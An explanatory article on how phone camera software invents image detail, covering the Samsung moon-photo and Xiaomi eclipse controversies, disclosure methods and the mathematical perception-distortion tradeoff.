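# How consumer AI comes to favour pleasing output over faithful output, and how disclosure can work

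## How a phone makes a picture and what counts as faithful

Output is faithful if it agrees with what a device captured or with what is true, and pleasing if users or raters like it. Consumer AI products often deliver both. A sharp portrait taken in good light is usually accurate as well as attractive, and a clear answer from a chatbot is often correct. But output can have one quality without the other, and phone cameras offer a well-documented case. Their software now adds detail that the sensor never recorded, usually by default and often with no notice to the person who sees the picture. A dispute over photographs of the moon drew public attention to the practice, and engineers and lawmakers have since worked on ways to disclose it, including signed records attached to the image file.

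Phones depend on software because their thin bodies only have room for a small sensor and aperture. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a review from Google and York University, compares a phone with a DSLR, the larger camera with interchangeable lenses. A phone's sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, against 36 by 24 for a full-size one. The phone's aperture gathers about a hundred times less light, but its processors offer about a hundred times more computing power, which phone makers use to compensate for the lack of light.

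### From sensor to screen

Suppose someone photographs a sign across a town square, and each letter is three pixels wide and five high on the sensor.

The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, one per pixel. Each cell converts light into electric charge, which the camera stores as a number. A filter over each cell passes only red, green or blue light, and the filters repeat in blocks of two green, one red and one blue. The fifteen cells behind one letter therefore yield fifteen numbers, about half of them for green. These raw values are noisy, partly because light arrives in particles and a small cell catches few of them. The software subtracts the small signal that cells produce even in darkness, fills in defective cells from their neighbours and brightens the corners of the frame, where the lens delivers less light.

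The software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from nearby pixels that measured them, a step called demosaicing. Two-thirds of the colour values in a digital picture are therefore reconstructed (Wronski and Milanfar, 2018, *See Better and Further with Super Res Zoom on the Pixel 3*). This is also true of pictures from large cameras.

Most phones also capture a burst of frames for each photograph, typically two to eight, and merge them, often before demosaicing or in place of it. The software picks one frame as the base, aligns the others to it and combines them. If nothing in the scene moves, averaging frames reduces noise by the square root of their number, so four frames halve it. Merging can also add resolution because hand tremor shifts the view by about a pixel from frame to frame. A cell that straddled the edge of a letter in one frame may fall wholly inside the letter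 in the next. Wronski and Milanfar describe an ideal case in which three extra frames, each offset by exactly one pixel, supply every missing colour, so the software doesn't need to interpolate. Everything that merging adds comes from further measurements of the same sign. Delbracio and colleagues put the gain in resolution at no more than about twofold magnification, and less in dim scenes, where it is harder to align frames to within half a pixel.

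The remaining steps finish the picture. White balance corrects for the colour of the light. Noise removal replaces each pixel with a weighted average of similar pixels, and if the setting is too strong it wipes out fine detail, such as the gap between the dot and the stem of an "i". Tone mapping squeezes the sensor's 1,024 or more brightness levels into the 256 or so that an ordinary image file holds, usually with added contrast. Sharpening exaggerates edges. A common method blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original and adds a fraction of the difference back:

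sharpened = **u** + κ(**u** − G**u**)

Here **u** is the image, G is the blur and κ is the strength of the effect. In their traditional form, these steps change how the letter looks, sometimes a lot, but they use only values from the photograph.

### Where measurement gives way to a prior

The photographer has zoomed in, so the phone must enlarge the sign. Enlarging it fourfold in each direction turns the patch of 15 pixels into one of 240. Even if merging the burst perfectly doubled the resolution in each direction, it would account for only 60 of them. Making a sharper, larger image from a small or blurred one is called super-resolution. Once the burst has no more detail to add, the remaining pixels must come from another source.

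Older software enlarges a letter by interpolating between the known pixels, which leaves it blurred. Newer software fills in what the sensor missed using a prior, which is what a model has learned about how things usually look. A network trained on many pairs of small and large images can turn a grey smudge into a crisp letter, because such smudges usually came from crisp letters. This step fills gaps instead of combining measurements. *How Pixel's Super Res Zoom works* gives a rough idea of where Google introduced such a step. On the Pixel 7 Pro, a neural network enhances detail beyond 20x zoom.

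*Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (Baker and Kanade, 2002) proved that the low-resolution images constrain the result less and less as magnification grows. At high enough magnification, assuming only that images are smooth gives an over-smooth picture, however many frames are used. Baker and Kanade's remedy was a "hallucination" algorithm, which recognised local features in faces and printed text and enhanced them accordingly. Research papers now use "hallucination" to mean detail in the output that the captured scene does not support. *SuperF* (Jyhne, Igel and colleagues, 2025) notes that super-resolution from a single image has to rely on strong priors and often produces structures that do not match reality, whereas real shifts between frames constrain multi-image super-resolution. It adds that such errors may be tolerable on a smartphone, but not in medicine or science.

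Demosaicing fills gaps too, and Delbracio and colleagues joke in a footnote that a naive consumer may be shocked to learn how much of the image "is made up". Simple demosaicing relies on neighbouring readings and assumes that colours change smoothly, so its failures show up as coloured fringes or blur. A learned prior adds regularities from other pictures, so it can fail by producing a well-formed letter that was never on the sign.

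How far a network goes in this direction depends on its training. Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto, distinguish two kinds of training goal in *Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images*. Reconstruction losses penalise any difference between the output and the true image, and tend to give blurry results where the input is ambiguous. Perceptual and adversarial losses reward output that resembles real photographs, and encourage crisp texture whether or not the signal supports it. An adversarial loss uses a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Engineers usually combine both kinds of goal and choose the balance between them.

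A phone is most likely to invent detail late in the pipeline, during digital zoom and when brightening dark scenes. It can also do so earlier if its maker uses a network with an adversarial loss for demosaicing, so the order of the steps alone does not show which pixels are based on measurement. Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, consider most such additions, which make edges and texture crisper, to be benign. They also show a photograph of distant printed text in which super-resolution changed "mail" to "mall". The "l" looked clean, so its appearance would not have revealed the error, but a second photograph, taken from closer up, confirmed that the letter was an "i".

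### Why "unprocessed" cannot be the test

Every viewable photograph has been processed, so being unprocessed can't be the test of whether a photograph is faithful. Raw values are a mosaic of single-colour readings in the sensor's own colour scale, and software must convert them into a viewable picture. According to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), more than a dozen steps can lie between the light striking the sensor and the picture on the screen. Punnappurath and colleagues note that even a phone's "raw" file is often a composite of several merged frames, and if the merging software is generative, the composite may itself contain invented detail.

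In *Telefon kameralarında yapay zeka fotoğrafları nasıl değiştiriyor?*, an article on the Turkish technology site Teknoblog, Küstür (2026) calls the expectation of an unprocessed phone photograph misleading. Küstür argues that what matters to users is being able to see where an app interprets the scene and where it changes the scene's content. Asking this is more useful than asking whether a photograph was processed, but answering it requires something to compare the picture with.

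### Three standards of faithfulness

A photograph can agree with the sensor data, with the scene, or with what the photographer saw or remembers.

The sensor standard can be stated exactly by modelling the measurement as y = f(x) + e, where x is the scene in full detail, f is the blurring and shrinking that the camera performs, and e is noise. A finished picture meets the standard if applying f to it gives y back, to within the noise. Anyone who has the raw data and knows f can check this, but the check is weak because many different pictures can shrink to the same few pixels.

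Under the scene standard, a picture is faithful if it matches x itself. Researchers can apply this standard in a test, where they have the ground truth (the true high-quality image), but phone users hardly ever have it.

An experiment in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows that an image can meet one standard and fail the other. The researchers shrank images of handwritten digits threefold and trained networks to restore them, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. A network trained without added noise restored the first hundred test images almost perfectly, including the digits not seen in training. Another network of the same design, trained with noise, turned a 4 into a 9. When shrunk again, that 9 matched the measurement to within the noise level, so it met the sensor standard despite being the wrong digit. Both networks had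 the same gap in their training, but noise had blurred the distinction between the two digits, so the prior determined which one the second network produced.

Research definitions combine these standards in different ways. *Hallucination Score* (2025) defines hallucination as anything that could not plausibly be present in the low-resolution input. Content that differs from the ground truth counts only to the extent that it looks recognisably anomalous. This definition suits grading odd textures and malformed faces, but on a strict reading "mall" would count for little, because the wrong letter looks normal.

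The memory standard, agreement with what the photographer saw or remembers, is the hardest to test and probably the closest to what many people want from a snapshot. It can conflict with the sensor standard, as white balance shows. Under a household bulb, white paper reflects yellowish light and the sensor records yellowish values, but the paper looks white to the photographer, whose eyes have adapted. The camera estimates the colour of the light and divides it out, so the paper comes out white in the picture too. This edit meets the memory standard but fails the sensor standard, because it discards a colour cast that was really there. Whether it matches the scene depends on whether "the scene" means the colour of the paper or the colour of the light.

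Correction of this sort can go wrong under unusual light. During large wildfires in California, nearly all cameras largely failed to capture the dark orange skies. Delbracio and colleagues attribute this to tuning for normal conditions and a bias towards pleasing pictures. Night photographs also differ from what people see, because human vision loses most of its colour in dim light, while phones are designed to make night pictures colourful and free of noise. Such a picture may be closer to the scene than what the photographer saw.

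### Tuning for what people like

Delbracio and colleagues, most of them at Google, write that mobile pipelines are "specifically tuned for producing aesthetically pleasing images". Specialists known in the trade as "golden eyes" do some of this tuning by hand, adjusting colour tables to give a brand its look. A maker may sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Neural pipelines can learn a look from examples. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) describes one that trains on reference images rendered in a chosen picture style, so its output counts as "correct" when it matches that style.

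Preference tuning trains a model directly to produce output that people like. The model produces several outputs for the same input, and people, or a second model that imitates their judgements, score them. Training then adjusts the model so that outputs like the favoured ones become more likely. Chatbot developers use the method on text. *DP²O-SR* (2025) applies it to super-resolution with automatic scorers, some of which assess only the finished picture, with no ground truth to compare it with. Scores for visual appeal rose, and the paper notes that such gains often come with a loss of measured accuracy. In the example of the sign, a scorer given only the enlarged picture has no basis for scoring a correct "i" above an equally crisp "l". Makers rarely publish their training objectives, so whether a particular phone contains a model trained this way usually has to be inferred.

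### Three kinds of silence

A silent enhancement is an alteration that is on by default and not announced where people see the result. The term covers noise removal as well as invented lettering, so it does not by itself imply deception. It also does not specify who is unaware of the alteration.

The phone may not tell the photographer that its software has altered a picture. Masud and colleagues give the example of a number plate too distant for the lens to resolve, which the zoom software renders in sharp but wrong characters. An owner unaware of the software would assume the characters were right. Later viewers may not be told either, even if the photographer knew, and it is this second omission that matters to a court or an insurer that receives the picture as evidence. The phone may also keep no copy of the unenhanced picture, in which case people warned to doubt the plate have nothing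 to check it against.

A phone that discloses one thing about a picture may still leave out others. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) describes a phone that stores the original beside the enhanced copy and records the use of AI in the file. The photographer can go back to the original, but someone who receives only the enhanced copy has to know to inspect the file. Punnappurath and colleagues propose storing a mask with each photograph to mark the pixels that software may have invented. This would help later viewers but would not show them what was there before.

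Masud and colleagues address that last problem. When a photo is taken, their method fits a small neural network that converts the finished picture back into the version from before the AI step, and stores the network in the image file, adding 180 kilobytes. They compared it with a much larger network that had only the finished picture to work from, and measured closeness to the earlier version in decibels, where higher is better. Their method scored slightly higher on enlarged photographs, 33.0 against 32.3, and much higher on brightened night scenes, 36.3 against 23.0. The second gap corresponds to roughly twenty times the squared error for the larger network, which could not tell from a brightened picture how dark the original was. Fitting the small network took about three seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, and the researchers have not yet shown it running on a phone.

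## Tests of phones on sale: the moon, the sun and generative zoom

An owner who suspects a phone of inventing detail usually has no accurate record of the scene to compare with the picture. A tester can build the scene, and so know exactly what is in it. In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos used this method to test Samsung phones' high-zoom moon photographs, and published the result as proof that they were fake.

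### A blurred moon on a screen

Samsung introduced 100x zoom, which it markets as Space Zoom, with the Galaxy S20 Ultra in 2020, and has promoted its phones' moon pictures ever since. According to MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023), the Reddit user ibreakphotos downloaded a sharp photograph of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the highlights and applied a Gaussian blur. The user then displayed the blurred image on a monitor in a dark room and photographed it from a distance with a Samsung phone, which produced a picture of a moon with craters. Most reports give the model as the Galaxy S23 Ultra, although Daring Fireball's *Reddit Post Seemingly Proves That Samsung’s Galaxy S-Series ‘Moon Photos’ Are Fake* (2023) notes that the post does not specify one.

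Each step of the preparation removed information. Blurring weakens fine detail without fully erasing it, so software can sometimes partly reverse it. Shrinking does more damage, because detail much smaller than a pixel disappears. The moon is about 3,500 kilometres across, so if it filled the small picture, each pixel covered about 20 kilometres of its surface. Clipping erases variation in the brightest areas by turning every tone above a chosen brightness into the same white.

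Merging frames cannot bring this detail back. Slightly shifted frames of the real moon can add real detail, but every frame of the monitor samples the same blurred disc, so even a perfect merge would only reproduce the blur. One of MacRumors' readers raised this objection in the comments, because Samsung had presented multiple frames as part of its method. In the notation used earlier, y = f(x) + e, the scene x was the blurred disc, so more measurements could reduce the camera's own losses but couldn't recover craters that x did not contain.

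The output was therefore unfaithful by the scene standard. In a photograph of the real moon, the same craters might be roughly correct, since they would be in roughly the right places. The experiment is evidence of where the detail comes from, but much weaker evidence of how accurate an ordinary moon photograph is.

In one of two follow-up tests, ibreakphotos pointed the phone at a monitor showing two blurred moons, one full and one half. HotHardware's *Are Samsung’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* reports that the full moon gained detail and the half moon stayed blurred. Because both were in the same frame, the monitor, lens and exposure cannot explain the difference, and neither can a sharpening filter applied evenly to the whole picture. The software must have selected the full moon and processed only that region. It is less clear why it did not process the half moon, since Samsung says its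 recogniser covers every phase from full to crescent. The recogniser may mark only one moon per picture.

The other follow-up tested whether the software had merely amplified faint traces of craters that survived the blur. The tester pasted a small, plain grey square, which had no such traces, onto the blurred moon. The phone added lunar detail there too, according to Android Authority's *Daily Authority* (2023), which is hard to describe as recovering captured detail. The result also suggests that the software could draw craters over a real object in front of the moon, though nobody in these reports tried that.

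Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that its writer, Sean Riley, and more than half a dozen colleagues tried to reproduce ibreakphotos's result with the same original image, and none came close. Riley's best picture was slightly less blurry than the source. He did not accuse ibreakphotos of lying, and said that differences in the software version, room lighting, amount of blur or monitor might matter.

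These failures only loosely limit how often the effect can occur. Suppose eight people each made one independent attempt on a phone that adds craters 30 per cent of the time. The chance that none of them would get added craters is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6 per cent. Eight failures therefore make a rate much above 30 per cent unlikely but do not rule out lower rates. The actual limit is weaker, because attempts by colleagues using the same image, and perhaps similar software and rooms, are not independent.

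TechHQ's *Another moon conspiracy* describes a 2021 investigation that also found no proof of faking. It tried to trigger the moon processing with a clove of garlic and a table tennis ball on a black background, and neither worked. But if the software adds lunar detail only after it recognises a moon, a test with garlic checks only the recognition, not whether detail is added. The blurred moon was a better test because it kept the outline and broad shading that a recogniser needs but removed the detail that the software would have to add. Riley's attempts may have failed for the same reason as the garlic test, if the recogniser did not respond to the disc on his screen.

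### Samsung's account of the moon

Samsung says its Scene Optimiser feature recognises the subject of a photograph and adjusts the processing to suit it. The company says it trained the feature on moon shapes from crescent to full, and that the feature can find the moon even in pictures outside the training set, but not when cloud is in front of it. Once the phone has found the moon, it adjusts the brightness, and in the early evening it makes the sky darker than it really is so that the moon stands out. If the user keeps the moon in focus for more than a second and a half, the phone also steadies the view with both optical and digital stabilisation.

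When the user presses the button, Scene Optimiser checks whether to apply what Samsung calls its detail enhancement engine. The camera takes more than ten pictures and merges them into one with less noise. Then the engine, a deep-learning model, removes the remaining noise and enhances the details further. MobileSyrup, citing Samsung's explanation, reports that this applies at 25x zoom and above.

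Samsung also said, in a statement in PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*, that the phone "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo". Users can stop the automatic enhancement by switching off Scene Optimiser in the camera settings.

The denial and the experiment's result can both be true. An overlay usually means a stored picture of the moon that the software lays over the photograph. A neural network trained on enough photographs of the moon can produce the right craters from its learned weights, without a stored picture. This is unusually easy with the moon because the same side always faces Earth, as PhoneArena points out in a defence of Samsung. HotHardware concluded that the phone does apply an overlay, but its evidence fits a network equally well. The difference hardly matters for faithfulness, because in either case the craters on the grey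 square came from outside the photograph.

Samsung's word "enhance" obscures this point because it covers both reducing noise in a crater that the sensor recorded and drawing a crater that the sensor missed. The company explains how it trained the recogniser but says much less about how it trained the enhancement engine, which adds the detail. It concedes that its software can go wrong in the way the experiment suggests, and promises improvements to reduce "potential confusion" between the real moon and an image of it. That treats the problem as the recogniser mistaking an image for the moon. A better recogniser would stop the phone from adding craters to photos of a monitor, but would not change how it processes the real moon.

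People who want a plainer picture can turn Scene Optimiser off, but they also lose its processing of subjects other than the moon. The option only helps photographers who know that the setting affects moon pictures, and they won't learn this from the phone if it enhances the picture without telling them.

### The eclipse of August 2026

Some owners of the Xiaomi 17 Ultra phone who photographed the solar eclipse over Europe on 12 August 2026 found craters on the sun in their pictures. *Bad buzz pour Xiaomi* (Estimbre, 2026) reports an explanation from Carlos Villasante, a Spanish user who had photographed the eclipse through a protective filter. He said the phone had detected a bright sphere, switched itself to its "Supermoon" mode and added the craters.

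Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography* describes a more controlled comparison by the French technology site Frandroid. Frandroid photographed the eclipse with a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, an Oppo Find X9 Ultra, a Google Pixel 10 Pro XL and a Xiaomi 17 Ultra, using the same solar filter and procedure for each. Only the Xiaomi put lunar texture on the sun. Notebookcheck's *Quite embarrassing for Leica* reports the same fault in a Reddit user's picture from a Xiaomi 17 Pro.

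Because the filter and the scene were the same for all four phones, neither can explain the craters by itself. Digital Camera World's *I can't stop laughing at these failed viral smartphone eclipse photos* cites a user who turned Supermoon mode off and got normal eclipse pictures from the same phone. Villasante's other shots, taken with manual settings, also came out well. These comparisons are close to a control, and together they strongly suggest that the mode caused the craters.

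The prior can explain the failure. Software is unlikely to mistake the unfiltered sun, a blinding glare in a bright sky, for the moon. Through a filter, the sun becomes a dim orange disc with a clean edge on a black background. Except during a solar eclipse, a lone bright disc in a dark frame at high zoom is almost always the moon. Suppose, for illustration, that 9,999 out of 10,000 such photographs show the moon and one shows a filtered sun. Software that labels them all "moon" is right 99.99 per cent of the time and would score very well in a test on everyday pictures. On the afternoon of an eclipse, nearly all such photographs show the sun, so the same software is wrong nearly every time. A partial eclipse adds to the difficulty because it can leave a crescent of sunlight that resembles a phase of the moon.

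The date, which a phone already has, could prevent the mistake. A solar eclipse can only happen at new moon, when the lit side of the moon faces away from Earth, so a brilliant disc in the sky that day could not be the moon. An appearance-based recogniser does not use the date unless its designers add it.

Once the software had classified the disc as the moon, the next step was to fill it with lunar texture. Xiaomi's own advice suggests that the phone also had evidence against doing this. A month before the eclipse, the company published a guide to photographing the moon, written with the photographer Andrea Rotili and summarised in TuttoAndroid's *La guida Xiaomi per fotografare la Luna durante le eclissi* (2026). For the bright part of a lunar eclipse, Rotili recommends manual Pro mode on the 17 Ultra, with low sensitivity (ISO 50 to 100) and a fast shutter (1/1000 to 1/2000 of a second)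 to avoid overexposing the crater details. He also advises using a tripod and saving the raw file.

This advice only makes sense if the lens and sensor can record some craters themselves, at least in good conditions. PetaPixel argued in 2023 that phone hardware cannot capture a detailed moon without AI, but that may no longer hold for the best telephoto cameras. If the 17 Ultra can record craters on the moon, then a well-exposed disc without visible craters is a sign that the disc has none. A picture that adds them conflicts with both the sensor data and the scene. An overexposed disc would be weaker evidence, because overexposure would hide real craters too.

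False detail is harder to notice in Samsung's moon pictures than in Xiaomi's sun pictures. When software adds correct craters to a picture of the real moon, the result matches other pictures of the moon, so the phone's owner has no reason to doubt it. Anyone who knows what the sun is can see that craters on it are wrong. The eclipse therefore exposed a process that may have been altering ordinary moon pictures unnoticed for as long as people had owned the phone.

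In 2023 PetaPixel described Supermoon on Xiaomi and Vivo phones as a mode separate from the main camera's zoom. A photographer who selects a mode with that name has at least a hint that the phone will treat the moon specially. In the 2026 reports the mode came on by itself. Users can turn it off in the settings, but it is a silent enhancement for anyone who hasn't looked there.

The number of eclipse photographs that went wrong is unknown. Frandroid compared one example of each phone, and people whose pictures came out normally had less reason to post them. The clean result from the Galaxy S26 Ultra does not show that Samsung has stopped adding detail to the moon, because the phone's recogniser may not have classified the sun as the moon. The reports from Creative Bloq, Notebookcheck and Digital Camera World include no reply from Xiaomi.

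### Zoom that works on any subject

Moon modes rely on knowledge of a single object. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which went on sale in August 2025, uses such knowledge on nearly everything a user can zoom in on. Its Pro Res Zoom feature works between 30x and 100x and runs a diffusion model on the phone. Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs and teaching the model to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from noise and removes it in steps. In super-resolution, the blurry photograph guides those steps, so the result keeps the photograph's outlines and colours while the model supplies the fine texture.

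A prior of this kind reflects how bricks, leaves and lettering tend to look across many photographs, and the wall in front of the camera may look different. There is no single correct answer, as there is for the near side of the moon. The model's additions are therefore harder to check than added craters, and more likely to be wrong in detail even when the software has identified the subject correctly. Distant text is a severe test because a few misplaced pixels can turn one word into another, as in the sign whose "mail" became "mall".

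Google limits Pro Res Zoom in ways that Samsung's account of its moon processing does not mention. The feature does not enhance people, which avoids the worst case, since a small change to a face can make it look like someone else's. Google also saves the original and a signed record of AI use. In Frandroid's eclipse test, the Pixel 10 Pro XL put no lunar texture on the sun. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the published accounts do not give the zoom level and the diffusion model may not have been running.

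Silent enhancement can also happen after a picture or video leaves the camera. In August 2025 the musicians and YouTubers Rick Beato and Rhett Shull complained that their Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, looked different on the site from the versions they had made, with smoother skin and oddly sharp edges. Rene Ritchie, YouTube's creator liaison, confirmed that the company was running an experiment on some Shorts. He said it used traditional machine learning, not generative AI, to reduce blur and noise, and likened it to what a modern phone does while recording.

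The comparison describes the technique fairly but is less persuasive as a justification. A phone processes footage for the person holding it, who can check the result before sharing it. YouTube altered finished work that its makers had already approved, without telling them. The makers could at least compare the published version with their own files, which ordinary viewers did not have.

### What a photograph owes its viewer

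Isaac Reynolds, who works on the Pixel camera at Google, gave the most direct defence of generative processing in an interview with The Verge, where he described generative AI as another algorithm with different artifacts. There is much truth in this, since every step from sensor to screen introduces errors, and photographers have long accepted blur from noise removal and halos from sharpening. Laptop Mag's Riley similarly argues that portrait mode adds blur that the lens did not produce, and that night modes combine several exposures into a picture no single one contained. He asks whether these are fake too, and suggests that most people want a good snapshot quickly, while those who want exactness can use Samsung's Expert RAW app.

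This defence depends heavily on the word "different", though. A crater added to a grey square or a changed letter on a sign gives the viewer specific, false information about the scene, whereas a halo around a roof does not. How easily someone can spot such an error also depends on what they already know. Everyone recognised that the sun has no craters, but few people could say whether a distant shop sign or the brickwork on an unfamiliar house was right.

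PetaPixel's report describes a case between these extremes. Another Reddit user, expectopoosio, posted a Samsung zoom photograph from 11 March 2023 in which a distant building's windows seemed to have turned into Korean or Chinese characters. Another photograph, taken in brighter daylight, showed fewer of them. Someone tried to translate the characters and got gibberish. PetaPixel could not determine which camera modes were active, so the case is weak evidence about any particular feature. If the photographs are genuine, though, they show an artifact that looks like information, a problem that the comparison with older algorithms leaves out.

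Some critics object less to the processing than to how companies sell it. PetaPixel considers Samsung's marketing more damning than the processing because the advertisements imply that the camera itself captures the detail in the moon photographs. Daring Fireball, which calls the photographs a scam, points out that nobody gets comparably impressive pictures of other objects at 100x. If the lens were responsible, other bright, distant objects should look as good.

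Xiaomi has chosen to talk about AI less in its marketing. In an interview with The Verge, reported by Digital Today, its communications director, Angus Ng, said at the launch of the 17 series that the company already used AI for image processing but did not promote it as prominently as Samsung does. He said consumers had responded badly when Xiaomi had done so. The phones still use the processing, but buyers now hear less about it, even though those who reacted badly might have wanted to know about features such as Supermoon mode before the eclipse.

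Public opinion on the moon pictures is less uniform. Android Authority's readers were split when it asked them in 2023 whether they cared that AI generated their moon shots, and some were apparently content to have a nice picture. Pixel Envy's *Moon Zoom Questions* calls Samsung's processing untruthful but not very consequential, since the software maps known detail onto a known object. It raises concerns about what happens as phones learn to recognise more kinds of scene. Pro Res Zoom has since gone further, because it doesn't need a list of known objects.

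Hillary Grigonis of Digital Camera World welcomes AI for autofocus and subject detection, but does not want devices that people use to record memories to generate things that are not there. This rule is clear and would have prevented the Xiaomi phone from adding craters to the sun. But it does not separate safe AI from unsafe AI as neatly as she suggests, because the Xiaomi's error began with subject detection. A detection mistake does much more damage when it determines what the software draws than when it only blurs the picture by focusing on the wrong object.

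None of these tests shows what the makers trained their models to do. The craters added to a blurred moon may come from a system that Samsung or Xiaomi tuned to please, but a model trained purely for accuracy on photographs of the moon would also learn to draw them. Training for accuracy and training for realism give different results mainly where the true detail is uncertain. The moon leaves little uncertainty because its visible face hardly changes, so if the blurred disc really is the moon, the accurate picture and the attractive one are nearly the same.

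## Why realism costs accuracy: the mathematical results

A blurred shop sign or brick wall, unlike a blurred moon, could have come from many different originals. In such cases, software generally cannot make its pictures both as accurate as possible and indistinguishable from real photographs. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved this for all restoration methods in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, so a phone maker cannot escape the conflict by building a better network, though capturing better data with the camera does ease it.

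### Accuracy and realism as quantities

Let X be the true picture, Y what the camera recorded, and X̂ the picture that the software makes from Y. Blau and Michaeli treat all three as random, because they consider the whole range of scenes that people photograph. Distortion is the average difference between output and truth:

E[Δ(X, X̂)]

Here E is the average over scenes, and Δ is any measure of difference that is zero when the two pictures match. The usual choice is squared error.

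Perceptual quality takes no account of which scene was in front of the camera. It is a distance between two distributions:

d(p_X, p_X̂)

The distribution p_X describes how often each possible picture occurs among real photographs, and p_X̂ describes how often it occurs among the software's outputs. A smaller difference between the two means more realistic outputs, and zero means that the outputs as a group are statistically identical to real photographs. Software could reach zero by discarding its input, Y, and returning a random real photograph, which would be perfectly realistic but unrelated to the scene.

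This definition corresponds to a test that researchers often run on people. An observer sees one picture, equally likely to be real or restored, and guesses which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability

p_success = ½ + ½ d_TV(p_X, p_X̂)

where d_TV, the total-variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of pictures. If the distributions coincide, the observer can do no better than toss a coin. If they do not overlap at all, the observer is always right. Researchers have not settled which distance best matches human perception, but the main theorem holds for nearly any choice.

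When accuracy is measured by squared error, the most accurate output is the average of all the pictures that could have produced Y, weighted by their probabilities. That average is usually blurry, even if each picture is sharp. If a smudge on a sign could be an "i" or an "l", the average is a faint blend of the two, which would not appear on a real sign.

Measuring error differently does not solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli added noise to images made up of a hundred small tiles, most of them handwritten digits and about one in eleven blank. Minimising squared error gave blurry digits. They also tried a measure that counts each answer as either right or wrong, which makes the software pick the most probable tile. As the noise increased, more and more tiles came out blank, because before the software saw the noisy image, a blank was 5,400 times more probable than any particular drawing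 of a digit. An image full of blanks looks nothing like the originals, even though blank was the most probable answer for each of those tiles.

Blau and Michaeli proved that no measure of error reliably makes the most accurate method give realistic output. If there is a single most accurate method, its output may be realistic in one setting, but an arbitrarily small change to the setting can make it unrealistic. If several methods tie for most accurate, at least one gives unrealistic output.

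### The boundary

The central object in the theory is a function that gives the best realism available to any method whose average error is at most D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Allowing more error never rules out a method, so P(D) cannot rise as D grows. For most distances d, the curve is also convex, meaning it bows towards the corner where error and unrealism are both zero. This is because software can always use one method for some photographs and another for the rest. The mixture has the average of the two methods' errors and is at least as realistic as their average.

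No method can fall below the curve. A method above it can still improve in both accuracy and realism. On the curve, improving either one worsens the other, until realism is perfect. Near the accurate end, giving up a little accuracy makes the output much more realistic, while the last step to perfect realism requires giving up a lot of accuracy.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 super-resolution programs at fourfold enlargement. On all six error measures, no program combined very low error with very high realism, and among the best programs the more realistic ones were less accurate. This comparison cannot confirm the theorem, because the lack of such a program might only have reflected the state of the art, and the realism score was an automated proxy for the distance used in the theorem. It does suggest that working programs were close enough to the limit for the tradeoff to matter.

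For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error. Suppose the software picks at random among the pictures that could have produced Y, in proportion to their probabilities. Its outputs then vary exactly as real pictures do. The original and the output are independent draws from the same distribution, so the squared difference between them is on average twice that between a single draw and the mean, and the mean is the estimate with the smallest squared error.

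### A worked example

Suppose the picture is a single number X, such as the amount by which one pixel is brighter or darker than average. X follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The camera records Y = X + N, where the noise N is independent of X and also has variance 1, so Y has variance 2. Blau and Michaeli solve this case for estimates of the form aY, which have a mean squared error of

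1 + 2a² − 2a

The error is smallest, at 0.5, when a is ½. But the estimate Y/2 has a variance of only 0.5, half that of real pixels. Bright pixels come out less bright and dark ones less dark, so texture fades towards grey, which is the equivalent of blur.

An ideal observer who saw one such number would answer "restored" if it was within about 0.83 of the average and "real" otherwise. This rule is right about 58 per cent of the time, a little better than chance. But a photograph has millions of pixels, and many weak clues together can make the observer almost certain.

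Multiplying Y by 1/√2 instead of ½ restores the natural variance of 1, so the observer can again do no better than chance, but the error rises to 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The rescaled estimate contains no new information about the scene, since it is the same measurement with more contrast.

Software could also draw a plausible answer at random. Given Y, the true value has mean Y/2 and variance 0.5, and a random draw from that distribution has an error of 1.0. Such a draw is as realistic overall as Y/√2 but much less accurate.

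If the noise variance falls to 0.25, for example because the sensor is larger, the most accurate estimate becomes 0.8Y and the rescaled estimate becomes about 0.894Y.

| Estimate | Realistic overall? | Error, noise variance 1 | Error, noise variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | No | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Rescaled to natural variance | Yes | 0.586 | 0.211 |
| Random draw given Y | Yes | 1.000 | 0.400 |

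The better measurement reduces the minimum error by a little over half, but it reduces the extra error needed for perfect realism to about an eighth of what it was, from 0.086 to 0.011.

A general formula gives the same figures. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, turned the question round and asked for the smallest error at a given level of realism P. They measured realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square change that would turn one distribution into the other. Whatever the distribution of pictures, the answer is

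D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

for P between 0 and P*. Here D* is the minimum error and P* is the distance from realism of the most accurate estimate. For two bell curves with the same mean, the distance is the difference between their standard deviations. In the first case P* is 1 − √0.5, or 0.293, and its square is 0.086, so perfect realism costs 0.5 + 0.086 = 0.586. In the second case P* is 1 − √0.8, or 0.106, and the total is 0.2 + 0.011 = 0.211.

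Freirich and colleagues also showed that blending the two end estimates gives every point in between. An equal blend of Y/2 and Y/√2 closes half the gap in realism but adds only a quarter of the extra error, for a total error of 0.521.

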